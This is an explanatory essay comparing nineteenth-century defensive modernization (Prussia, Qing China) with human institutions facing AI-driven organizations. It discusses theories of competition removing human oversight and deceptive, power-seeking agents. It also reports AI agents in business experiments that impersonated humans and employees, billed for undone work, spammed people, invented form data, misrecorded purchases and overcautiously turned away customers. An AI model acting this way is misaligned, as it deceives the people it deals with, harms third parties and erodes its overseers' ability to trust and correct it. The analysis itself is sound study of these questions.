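# Can Human Institutions Reform Fast Enough to Hold Their Own Against AI-Driven Organizations?

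## Defensive modernization and the argument about AI

A nineteenth-century government that feared a stronger foreign power could buy rifles from dealers and fairly quickly train recruits to fire them. It could also change how it collected taxes, whom it took into the army and the civil service, and who had the authority to give orders. With these reforms, it could pay for rifles and ammunition every year and put competent officers in command of the soldiers. Many governments bought rifles, but fewer made the reforms, because they took longer and removed powerful people from their positions.

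Defensive modernization is reform that a state or other institution undertakes mainly to avoid defeat or displacement by a stronger rival. An institution here is any lasting body or system of rules through which people govern, produce, judge or teach, such as a state, a court or a tax system. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers expect AI-driven organizations to emerge, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns them. If these turn out to be much faster and cheaper than human organizations, then governments, firms and universities will face something like the choice states faced in the past between buying new equipment and rebuilding the institutions that support it.

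### Where the term comes from

Historians associate the term "defensive modernization" with Hans-Ulrich Wehler, who used it in the subtitle of the first volume (1987) of his multi-volume history of German society. Wehler applied it to the reforms in Prussia after Napoleon defeated the kingdom in 1806, and to those in the Confederation of the Rhine, the league of German states under Napoleon's protection.

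The idea appeared two decades before Wehler's book, and the phrase may have too. In 1964 Robert Ward and Dankwart Rustow edited a comparison of political modernization in Japan and Turkey. Esenbel (2006), in *Reflections on Japanese and Turkish modernization and global history*, sums up their conclusion as "successful defensive modernization" against the threat of colonization, though the wording may be Esenbel's rather than theirs.

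The term "defensive modernization" describes a state's motive for reform, whether or not the reform succeeds. Wegner (2015), in *Defensive modernization in Germany and in the Habsburg Empire*, applies it to both places, which faced the same Napoleonic threat but responded differently. In the German states, liberal reformers struck a bargain with the nobility that made capitalist institutions acceptable to the people in power, and economic growth accelerated. The Austrian emperor depended on a nobility of many nationalities, which kept the central state weak. The ruling coalition there either delayed capitalism or combined it with protectionism for its own benefit.

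### Tools and institutions

Tool adoption means adopting a rival's equipment or techniques without changing authority, recruitment, finance or procedure. The usual example is Qing China, which acquired modern guns and warships while its government remained "an almost unbelievably weak [financial] instrument," a phrase that *Study of Modernization in China & Japan* (Smith, 1976) quotes from another historian.

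Institutional reform means changing who decides, whom the organization recruits, how it raises money and how it arranges work, so that people can make full use of new tools. Prussia after 1806 is a good example, partly because few of its reforms involved equipment. The peace of 1807 took about half the kingdom's territory and imposed an indemnity of 120 million francs, more than its old revenue system could raise. Its ministers, chiefly Karl vom Stein and Karl August von Hardenberg, abolished serfdom, attacked guild monopolies and reorganized the administration by subject instead of by region. The king announced that any fighting man could become an officer, whatever his class.

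The two are not always easy to separate. An arsenal needs engineers, engineers need schools, and schools need funding, so a government that wants only the guns may end up partway into reform without having decided on it. Still, military historians have independently noticed a similar distinction. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* explains that Dupuy thought technological innovation was crucial in war but did not believe that technology by itself had decided who won. He allowed one possible exception, nuclear weapons, and that exception will matter for AI.

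### Why competition might force institutions to change

Hardenberg and his circle argued in a memorandum of September 1807 that Prussia had no real choice but to adopt the principles of the French Revolution, which had become so powerful that a state that refused them could expect to be either ruined or forced to accept them. Neorealism, a theory of international relations that Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979, generalizes this kind of reasoning. According to the theory, the absence of any authority above states to protect them shapes their conduct more than their cultures or ideologies do.

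Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, describe the mechanism as a loop. One state finds a more efficient way to generate power. A rival copies it to avoid falling behind, then looks for its own improvement, which others copy in turn. They quote the political scientist Barry Posen: "Those who fail to imitate are unlikely to survive."

The claim covers more than weapons. A formidable army needs a lot of revenue, which requires an efficient tax system, which in turn requires an administration that helps the economy grow or at least doesn't hinder it. Military pressure therefore also becomes pressure to build state capacity, a government's ability to raise revenue, enforce its decisions and deliver defence and services across its territory. This pressure is supposed to override even ideology. Lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of revolutionary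 regimes, which copy their competitors' military practices even when these conflict with their own beliefs.

Posen's sentence could describe either learning, in which leaders see what works and adopt it, or selection, in which the institutions that adopt it survive and the rest disappear, whether or not anybody learned anything. Under selection, every surviving institution has the better practices, even if most of the original institutions failed to reform. Learning can also be slow even where the incentives are strong. Haym and Motin mention General Motors and Ford, which needed many years to adapt to Japanese production methods in the 1980s, despite intense competition from the companies that used them.

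Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, extends the argument from states to technology and society in general. He argues that economic and military competition limits which social and technical arrangements can last, a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Dafoe, who was then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, presented the theory as a way to resolve an old dispute. Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had described technology almost as a force that pulls people in its own direction. Later historians and sociologists studied how particular machines came about and found that people with competing ideas had made choices. One well-known formula on their side was that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe responds that military and economic competition "forces us through."

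Dafoe argues roughly as follows. Any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group uses it to gain wealth or military strength, the rest eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to those who have. People stay free in local matters and over short periods, even though competition shapes whole ways of living in the long run. Dafoe takes one example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain's early electricity came from small local plants, which arguably suited the country's ideas about local democracy, and this arrangement lasted until its costs became excessive and Britain switched to a national grid. Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers could turn away from firearms for some two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

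Defensive modernization doesn't require a lost war, because leaders can anticipate defeat and reform to prevent it. Dafoe admits that this makes the theory harder to check, because a reform made in response to an anticipated threat can look just like one made out of ideology or admiration for a richer country.

How tightly competition constrains societies is disputed. Dafoe himself grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks that claims about losing ground to an adversary can still push a country into internal reform. In *No True Scotland*, the newsletter writer criticalmaas collects premodern cases in which societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and concludes that more paths are viable than people tend to assume, but also asks whether such cases carry over to the modern era. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects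 to determinism on different grounds, arguing that institutions with their own interests steer innovations as they develop, so technology and society shape each other. Its main historical example is the Manhattan Project and the military–industrial complex that grew up afterwards. That example seems to support both sides, since institutions certainly steered the technology but were driven in good part by military rivalry.

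The argument about AI requires only that competition rule out some institutions soon enough to matter. It does not depend on a strong determinism about what the surviving institutions look like.

### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI-driven organizations will put strong competitive pressure on human institutions.
2. Adding AI tools to otherwise unchanged institutions will not meet that pressure.
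3. Institutions can carry out deeper restructuring in time.
4. A restructured institution still serves the people it exists to protect.

Someone who accepts all four premises should conclude that human institutions ought to restructure around AI, not just equip themselves with it. The premises are independent enough that a person can easily accept some and reject others. Which one fails also matters, because human institutions are better off than the argument implies if the pressure never comes or tools turn out to be enough, and worse off if restructuring comes too late or leaves people out.

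The reasons to expect pressure come mostly from markets. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about how people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them, Jan Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that cede substantial control to AI systems. They also predict that investors will have strong incentives to back AI-driven firms. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that certain advanced AI systems already act as centers of power, not only as instruments of existing institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they face autonomous agents.

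Premise 1 would be false if organizations under AI direction remained no better than well-run human ones, or if laws, customers and voters kept them out of important work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* is sceptical of sweeping forecasts in which AI dissolves human institutions, and compares them unfavourably with science fiction, on the ground that novelists usually take more care over complications. The argument from market competition also has a gap, because a court or a tax office has no competitor on its own territory. Pressure on it would have to come indirectly, from a rival state or from firms it can no longer supervise. Without such pressure, the premise would hold for companies but not for much of government.

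*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) treats adopting AI as an organizational change that often requires successful companies to redesign workflows, retrain employees and even alter their structure. Premise 2 would be false if institutions that changed only their software kept up with rivals that had reorganized. This could happen if AI systems were good enough to fill existing posts, so that a ministry could keep its departments, ranks and procedures and get more out of them. It could also happen if AI resembles Dupuy's exception, nuclear weapons, more than it resembles the rifle. Nuclear weapons may have altered the balance of power by themselves, and acquiring AI could likewise matter more than any reorganization.

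Premise 3 depends on how fast reform moves relative to the pressure, so a fast reform can still come too late. Law and institutions have tended to move slowly while AI has moved fast, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The premise would be false if restructuring took decades and the pressure arrived in years. It would also be false if leaders recognized the need for reform only after their rivals were too far ahead to catch, which is a real possibility where the pressure builds gradually. Smith named a sustained sense of crisis as one of the two things that made Meiji Japan's reforms possible, and falling behind slowly may never feel like a crisis. Competition could also use up the means of reform while institutions were still deliberating. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a cycle in which the expectation of capable AI leads to less investment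 in people's skills, which then makes the shift to AI more necessary.

The Prussian state recovered, but its reforms did not clearly benefit many of its subjects. They freed some peasants but, by liberalizing landholding, condemned many of them to poverty, while the nobility gave up privileges and strengthened its overall position. Esenbel reports that John Dower made a related complaint about the 1960s modernization studies of Japan, accusing them of stressing stable and harmonious development and disregarding ultranationalism, aggression in Asia and the misery of the peasantry.

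With AI the worry goes further, because the reform itself may consist of removing people. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that managers who regard replacing labour as modern in itself can mistake the "liquidation" of an institution's human capacities for efficiency. *Who's in Charge?* describes how human–AI teams could outcompete people working without AI while the values in their output drift away from those that human-only teams would express. Premise 4 would be false if restructured institutions could hold their own only where people no longer decided or benefited much. Premise 4 is also in tension with premise 3, since the quickest way to restructure an institution around AI may well be to stop waiting for the people in it.

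## What AI-driven organizations are and why they might outcompete human ones

Premise 1 is about organizations, and a firm can use a lot of AI without becoming AI-driven. Most familiar is the firm where people do the work with AI's help, as when an accountant asks a model to draft a letter, then reads and sends it. In a more automated firm, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by operating software) do most of the work, while the remaining staff assign tasks and check results. In the most automated firms, the agents also make the operating decisions, such as what to sell, whom to hire and which supplier to use. People may still own such a firm, sit on its board or do manual work for it.

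The argument applies only to firms at or near the far end of this scale. A firm with AI assistants still moves at the pace of its staff. Whether a firm of supervisors qualifies depends on how much they check. If they approve every price and purchase, their working hours limit the firm, however fast the agents are. If they read a weekly summary and intervene twice a year, AI is making most of the operating decisions and the firm is effectively AI-driven.

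The argument also applies to firms that keep some human staff. Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. He expects companies to keep their top executives but employ fewer people beneath them. "I wouldn't think that the COO in the future has that many colleagues," he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

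### Where the advantage would come from

A company that wants a second good tax lawyer has to hire one or wait years while somebody trains. If a model can do the work, the company can start a second copy for the price of the computing it uses. It could also multiply its workforce for one busy week and shrink it afterwards, without recruiting or dismissing anybody. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect investors to favour AI-driven firms partly because they can grow more easily.

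Agents also work through the night, and many work faster than people. This saves the most time where work is mostly delayed by waiting for decisions. If a project needs ten decisions in sequence and a manager takes a day to make each one, the delays add up to two working weeks, which agents might cut to an afternoon. They would save much less time on a building site, where concrete still needs time to set.

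Lessons could also spread faster in AI-driven organizations. When a salesperson discovers a better way to handle complaints, colleagues have to hear about it and practise it, whereas an engineer who updates a model or its instructions changes every copy at once. For now this mostly depends on the engineer, because models don't usually retain lessons from their work permanently. Copies also have the same faults, so if one makes a mistake, the others probably will too.

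The last claimed advantage is coordination. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has argued that a chief executive's orders lose some accuracy at each level of management, and that millions of agents could carry them out in unison. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a social technology quotes and disputes this claim, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom. He thought that central orders might account for only a small part of coordination, and that most of it happens when people in different departments adjust to one another. Agents can also adjust to one another by exchanging messages, but somebody has to design that exchange well, and having agents follow orders faithfully doesn't solve that problem.

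### Why competition might remove human oversight

These mechanisms would make AI useful to any firm, including one that keeps people in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and predicts that closely supervised firms will fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. There would then be too much work, moving too quickly, for people to follow closely. A firm that insisted on checking everything would have to slow its agents down, while its competitors would not. The paper adds that regulation may widen the gap, since employers of people must observe minimum wages and safety rules and pay social security contributions, while AI labour has few equivalent costs.

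Two years earlier, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), partly through a hypothetical story. Managers at first check an AI's output carefully. After months or years without having to correct it, they drop the checks to save money. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and give the AI bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire so that it can pursue those goals. Firms that give AIs this autonomy outcompete those that refuse.

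Hendrycks expects companies under these conditions to set different limits on their agents, and some to replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law." An agent under the looser rule has more options, so he expects it to do better on the whole and other firms to copy it. After enough rounds of copying, deceptive and power-seeking agents would be common even if nobody had set out to build them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this process, because they think people can lose influence even to AI systems that have no coordinated plan to take power.

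Both versions depend on the human check becoming worth less than it costs. Suppose a check costs *c* in wages and delay, and has probability *p* of catching a mistake that would have cost the firm *L*. The check is worth keeping as long as *pL* is greater than *c*. Better AI lowers *p*, and faster rivals raise *c* because waiting loses more business, but neither necessarily lowers *L*. So competition should remove people from routine orders long before it removes them from mergers, or from anything that could put the owner in court. People would keep a formal veto over the largest decisions, though AI would probably have prepared the options.

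The evolutionary version also runs together two kinds of selection. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, separates them with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

w̄ Δπ̄ = Cov(w_g, π_g) + E[Cov(w_ig, π_ig)]

Here π stands for performance and w for fitness, meaning how much a firm or an agent expands its share. The bars mark averages, *g* labels a firm and *i* a member of it. The first term on the right is positive when better-performing firms grow at the expense of worse ones. The second averages the same relationship among the members inside each firm, and it can be negative. If managers copy the agents that report the best results and those reports are exaggerated, bad agents will spread inside the firm even while it grows.

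Hendrycks points out that millions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime, which applies to the equation's second term. Selection between firms happens only as companies run out of money, lose customers or imitate one another, which usually takes much longer. The equation only adds up changes, so it can't be used to predict how strong either kind of selection will be.

### Businesses that AI has actually run

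In the best-documented attempt to have an AI run a business, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop began as a small fridge. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a customer database and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. In that phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

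For the second phase, Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, named Seymour Cash, to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. They ran on the same underlying model, so the manager had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer helped much more than adding the manager. Anthropic's staff concluded that "bureaucracy matters," which counts against the idea that AI-driven firms will win by doing without it.

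Vending machines remain the strongest case. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven of them in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents made all the business decisions and could pay the company a fee to restock the machines. Petersson said in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better, though he has an interest in saying so because his company promotes a platform for autonomous businesses. Models also score well in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where they run a simulated vending business for a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in September 2026 with an average final balance of about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at about $11,200.

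AI agents have done worse at running real shops. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, with human baristas and a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used. Some days it bought too much bread, and other days it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona bought the same things again because older orders no longer fit in the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget.

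Some of that spending went on setting up, so a loss in the first month meant little. But the café hadn't recovered by November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A copy of a trained AI worker may cost only the computing needed to run it, but with so few sales, that cost alone can use up the revenue.

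Two tests from the autumn gave newer models more freedom and less time. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done (the researchers voided the invoices), and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Most of the agents chose to stay idle for most of the test, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. The experiment still cost about $2,800 in model fees, compared with $360 for everything the agents bought. That is roughly $130 a day for each agent, so it isn't clear that they were cheap labour.

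Andon Labs ran the other test with three of the strongest models available. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 for each business, a bank account and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All fifteen businesses lost money, with losses from $18 to $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that together they made 12 sales worth about $826 in 77 hours and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of the models.

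Astra ranked first without selling anything, because it spent the least. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor it could have provided in time. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of permit reports for builders and programmes for funerals, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent typically for human-run businesses.

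The test is also very weak evidence against Hendrycks's prediction that looser limits win. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have, yet it finished last. Fable sold the most, though it refused to give a false date. Five businesses per model over three days is too small a sample to show much, and a human founder with $1,000 and the same three days might well have lost money too.

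Andon Labs concluded that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. That seems fair for vending machines, but the evidence is thinner for shops and cafés, and Petersson himself says that agents do better with simpler operations. He estimates that AI could replace the people at a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in about five, but the café's accounts don't support dates that precise. In late 2026, organizations at the far end of the scale exist mainly as small experiments and put no serious pressure on human competitors. Hendrycks's story begins with a long period in which nobody needs to correct the AI, which none of these businesses has had.

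### Work that many copies can share

Running a shop may be a poor test of what copying agents can do, because a café needs one manager who remembers the bread order and would gain little from having a thousand. A firm searching a large body of data, by contrast, can divide it up and give each piece to a separate copy. A laboratory that did this could have a real advantage over one that had to employ people for the whole search. But if people still chose where to search, the laboratory would belong in the middle of the scale, because the agents wouldn't be deciding what to investigate.

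Lichtenberg describes a demonstration in which Andon Labs had a single agent buy supplies for a conference while about 25 Fortune journalists sent it requests. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. If so, many copies with one narrow task each should do better than one agent with many tasks. That would favour AI-driven organizations in work that divides easily, but it wouldn't help much in ordinary management, where someone has to keep track of the whole business.

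### Law, trust and physical assets

Human organizations hold licences, leases, buildings and reputations, and their leaders can be held responsible when something goes wrong. Experiments offer some evidence that this matters. An AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, but the startup formally employs them. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). By then, Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

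Agents also make legal mistakes that could be expensive for their owners. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also offered a colleague security work at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In the December test, Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times.

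But most of these obstacles protect human owners, and the definition of an AI-driven organization allows them. A company can sign the lease, employ the baristas and accept liability while an agent runs everything day to day. The Stockholm café works this way, and it passed a Swedish labour inspection. An established firm could also hand its operations to AI and keep its warehouses, licences and name, so the competitor a human-run firm should fear may be an old rival that has converted rather than a startup with no staff.

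Liability slows the change more than it prevents it. An owner who must pay for false invoices has good reason to keep people checking them, and this is the case where *L* is large. The obstacle is hardest to get around where the law requires a particular person to exercise judgment, as it generally does with a judge or a surgeon. Having a human owner isn't enough in those jobs, and AI can take them over only if legislators change the rules.

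### AI as a social technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a deeper objection to picturing AI as a rival actor at all. It groups large language models with markets and bureaucracies as "social technologies," which organize relations among people. All of them work by simplifying. A price reduces everything that went into making a product to one number, and a census category reduces a household to an entry in a table. A language model condenses an enormous body of text, and its users deal indirectly with the people who wrote that text. Each simplification leaves things out, which helps some groups and hurts others.

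So the essay predicts that AI will shift old problems more than solve them. In China, senior officials judged provincial administrators by statistics such as GDP, and the administrators learned to manipulate those statistics. If the same officials relied on AI-generated reports, their subordinates could try to influence the documents the AI drew on. AI might strengthen either the officials or their subordinates, depending on details nobody can predict.

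The essay also questions whether AI will be systematically better than people at the central work of a bureaucracy, which is choosing between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Depression, the Works Progress Administration, a US employment agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. An optimizer needs a relative weight for each aim, and setting those weights is a political decision.

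Premise 1 can hold even if much of this is true, because competitive pressure doesn't require AI to have aims of its own. Markets and bureaucracies have none either, yet in the essay's words they "devoured older and more intimate forms of social organization." The rival in premise 1 is an organization that uses AI to run itself, just as a nineteenth-century kingdom's rival was a state with a modern bureaucracy.

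A firm that relied on AI would still have an advantage if the AI weighed incomparable aims only about as well as people do, but in minutes and at a fraction of the cost. The objection is much stronger for governments. A company can at least use its profits to judge whether its agents are doing well, while a welfare office has no comparable measure. Deciding faster doesn't give an agency an advantage if it pursues the wrong aims.

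## Qing China: new weapons first, new institutions late

Historians have often used China to illustrate premise 2, that tools alone will not save an unreformed institution. The Qing dynasty, which had ruled China since 1644, lost two wars to European powers between 1839 and 1860. During the second, it was also fighting the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in southern China that lasted from 1850 to 1864. For more than thirty years afterwards, Qing officials acquired Western weapons and machines, but they began to rebuild the state itself only after losing a war to Japan.

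In 1861, the scholar Feng Guifen wrote that China had one thing to learn from the barbarians, "strong ships and effective guns" (quoted in American Affairs' *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture*). The same proposals also included schools to teach Western languages and science, but they left the existing government in place, and so did the officials who acted on them.

### What the Self-Strengthening Movement built

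Historians call this effort the Self-Strengthening Movement and usually date it from 1861 to 1895. A few powerful provincial officials led it, and it was never a national policy. The most important of these officials was Li Hongzhang, who had helped defeat the Taiping rebels.

In 1865 Li approved the purchase of an American machine shop in Shanghai, which became the Jiangnan Arsenal. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman, 2004) describes the arsenal's growth. In 1867 it was making fifteen muskets a day. Between 1868 and 1876 its workers built eleven ships, ten of them warships, and made every part, including the engines. By 1892 it had nearly 3,000 workers and could produce rapid-firing guns.

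The other major project was the navy yard at Fuzhou, on the southeast coast, which Zuo Zongtang founded in 1866 with French help. At its peak it employed 3,000 people. It taught shipbuilding in French at one school and navigation in English at another, and from 1877 it sent graduates to Europe for further training.

Elman lists 21 arsenals, shipyards, mines and ironworks that officials founded between 1861 and 1892. The government also opened language schools in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Translators at Jiangnan had published 98 Western works by mid-1879, but they had few readers for such a large country. A book on Krupp guns sold 904 copies in eight years. Li bought ironclad warships from Germany for the northern (Beiyang) fleet, and by 1890 China had the eighth-largest navy in the world, according to American Affairs.

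Most of the institutions around these projects stayed as they were, and the land tax changed little. Men still became officials mainly by passing examinations in the Confucian classics. Students at the Jiangnan school therefore practised examination essays as well as algebra, and the school hoped its graduates would pass. A proposal for a special civil examination in mathematics met opposition in the 1870s. Engineers ranked below classical scholars.

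The court deliberately left the command of the armies unchanged. The Manchus were a small minority and had kept power for two centuries partly by balancing military forces against one another. Smith argues that they feared upsetting this balance. They worried more about revolts than about invasion, and limited changes had been enough to defeat the rebels. The throne did not take its first concrete steps to dismantle the Banner system, the dynasty's old and expensive hereditary army, until 1907, and it soon reversed them.

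### Why the tools achieved so little

Pong reports in *Keeping the Foochow Navy Yard Afloat* (1987) that the Fuzhou yard's founders thought they had provided ample funding for a dockyard, an academy and sixteen gunboats within five years. Zuo expected the yard to cost 600,000 taels a year to run (a tael of silver was worth about 1.4 silver dollars) and planned to fund it from customs duties and trade taxes in nearby provinces. The yard launched fifteen ships between 1869 and early 1874, but only nineteen more by 1897.

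The yard's problems were mostly financial. Traditional Qing budgets made no allowance for inflation, growth or retooling, and European engineers kept making the yard's designs obsolete. Chinese yards didn't start building the more efficient compound engine until 1877, because they lacked the money. After 1880 the local customs office stopped paying the full 600,000 taels regularly. In the 1890s it paid between 200,000 and 300,000, and by 1895 less than 200,000. Nobody in Beijing was responsible for making up the difference. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, blame the lack of a central fiscal system, which left the yard dependent on improvised local arrangements. Corruption and nepotism used up more of the money. Conservative hostility seems to have mattered less here, since Pong, in *The Foochow Navy Yard*, finds that the gentry hardly opposed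 the project.

Accounts of China's first working railway give conservatives and local crowds a larger role. The British firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. built the line, about nine miles long, near Shanghai without the government's permission. It ran from June 1876 to October 1877, and the government then bought it and tore it up. Koyama and colleagues mention unrest among local people, many of whom distrusted railways. Bodies and Structures 2.0's *China's First Railroads* gives more weight to officials' worries about the railway's political and economic effects and to the lack of proper consent from the throne.

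But Shen Baozhen, the governor-general who had the line removed, was a reformer who had previously run the Fuzhou yard, and he ordered the materials sent to Taiwan for rebuilding. The money never came, and the materials rusted there. *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) argues that the underlying problem was that the government couldn't raise funds for projects that needed a lot of capital. This helps correct accounts that blame superstition, which can explain why officials removed the line but not why a reformer couldn't rebuild it in Taiwan.

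The shortage of money went well beyond railways and shipyards. Haym and Motin put state revenue at about 30 million taels a year in 1800 and barely more in 1890, though the later figure may leave out a large amount that the provinces kept. During the Taiping Rebellion, the court had let the provinces collect the lijin, a new tax on goods in transit. Elman notes that this tax and customs duties helped pay for the arsenals. Still, at 600,000 taels a year, Fuzhou alone would have needed about 2 percent of a revenue of 30 million.

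The court left the land tax alone because it feared revolts and expected local officials to misuse extra revenue and grow more powerful. Because their salaries were low, these officials lived partly on unofficial fees, and as a result much of the money people paid never reached the treasury. When the government did raise taxes after the rebellion, provincial administrators granted informal reductions that offset the increase. The reformer Huang Zunxian thought China could raise five or six times as much revenue, but most influential officials resisted tax reform until the end of the century.

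The rebellion had also changed who controlled the soldiers. Beijing had allowed provincial leaders to raise their own armies, which didn't depend on state money and were loyal to the men who led them. The court never fully took this power back, but it didn't trust the provinces with it. According to Koyama and colleagues, the court required new administrative bodies to have its approval and quietly encouraged scholars to attack prominent provincial officials. Li wrote privately that when he looked in the mirror he saw a man in grave danger.

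China's navy was divided into four separate fleets. When the French attacked at Fuzhou in 1884, only eleven of China's more than fifty modern naval ships were there. Eight French vessels had sailed past the river forts unchallenged, because neither country had declared war, and anchored nearby. Li sent two ships from the north but then withdrew them, saying he needed them against Japan in Korea. The French destroyed the Fuzhou fleet in about fifteen minutes, sinking nine of the eleven ships, according to The China Project's *China's 'southern disaster'* (2023). Better coordination might not have saved the Chinese ships, because they were wooden and at least nine years old. The court demanded a unified navy afterwards, but its new Navy Board ended up competing with Li's fleet for money.

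Some enterprises that were organized differently did better. Elman cites the historian Hatano Yoshihiro, who contrasted the arsenals, which officials ran as government bureaus, with companies such as the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, which ran for profit and competed successfully with foreign firms. By 1876 it was the largest shipping company in China, but it also had 2.15 million taels in interest-free government loans, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, it suggests that Chinese managers could use Western machinery well enough when the organization suited the work.

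### The war with Japan, 1894–95

China and Japan went to war over Korea in July 1894. Most foreign newspapers expected China to win, and its naval totals made that reasonable. These are Elman's figures:

| | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Large warships | about 65, in four fleets | 32, in one fleet |
| Torpedo boats | 43 | 23 |
| Ships at the battle of the Yalu | 12 | 12 |

The Beiyang fleet roughly equalled the whole Japanese navy, but it fought almost alone. Officers of the southern fleet mostly stayed out of the war, partly in revenge for Li's conduct in 1884.

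The two navies met near the mouth of the Yalu River on September 17. The Chinese ships had thicker armour and could fire a heavier single salvo, but the Japanese ships were faster, and their quick-firing guns could deliver about three times the weight of shells in a sustained exchange. About 10 percent of Chinese shots hit, compared with about 15 percent of Japanese ones. The Chinese were also short of ammunition, and some of their shells contained cement instead of explosive. One British observer reported that Chinese ships had half their crews while someone collected pay for full crews.

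Some of this was a difference in equipment, and newer guns would have helped China. But the government had cut naval budgets between 1885 and 1894, and new guns would not have brought the southern fleet north or stopped suppliers from filling shells with cement.

On land, New World Encyclopedia's *First Sino-Japanese War* gives China 630,000 men and Japan 240,000. The Chinese total is misleading because the government couldn't bring those men together. Fung (1996), in *Testing the Self-Strengthening*, rejects the idea that China could have won by mobilizing the whole country, since it had no way to do so. The Chinese were outnumbered at the major battles. Fung also finds that Chinese soldiers had weapons about as good as those of the Japanese but shot much less accurately because they had less training.

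Japanese troops took Pyongyang in September, Port Arthur in November and Weihaiwei, a base of the Beiyang fleet, in February. With Beijing under threat, China asked for peace. In the treaty of April 1895 it ceded Taiwan and agreed to pay a large indemnity.

### Was the failure clear only in hindsight?

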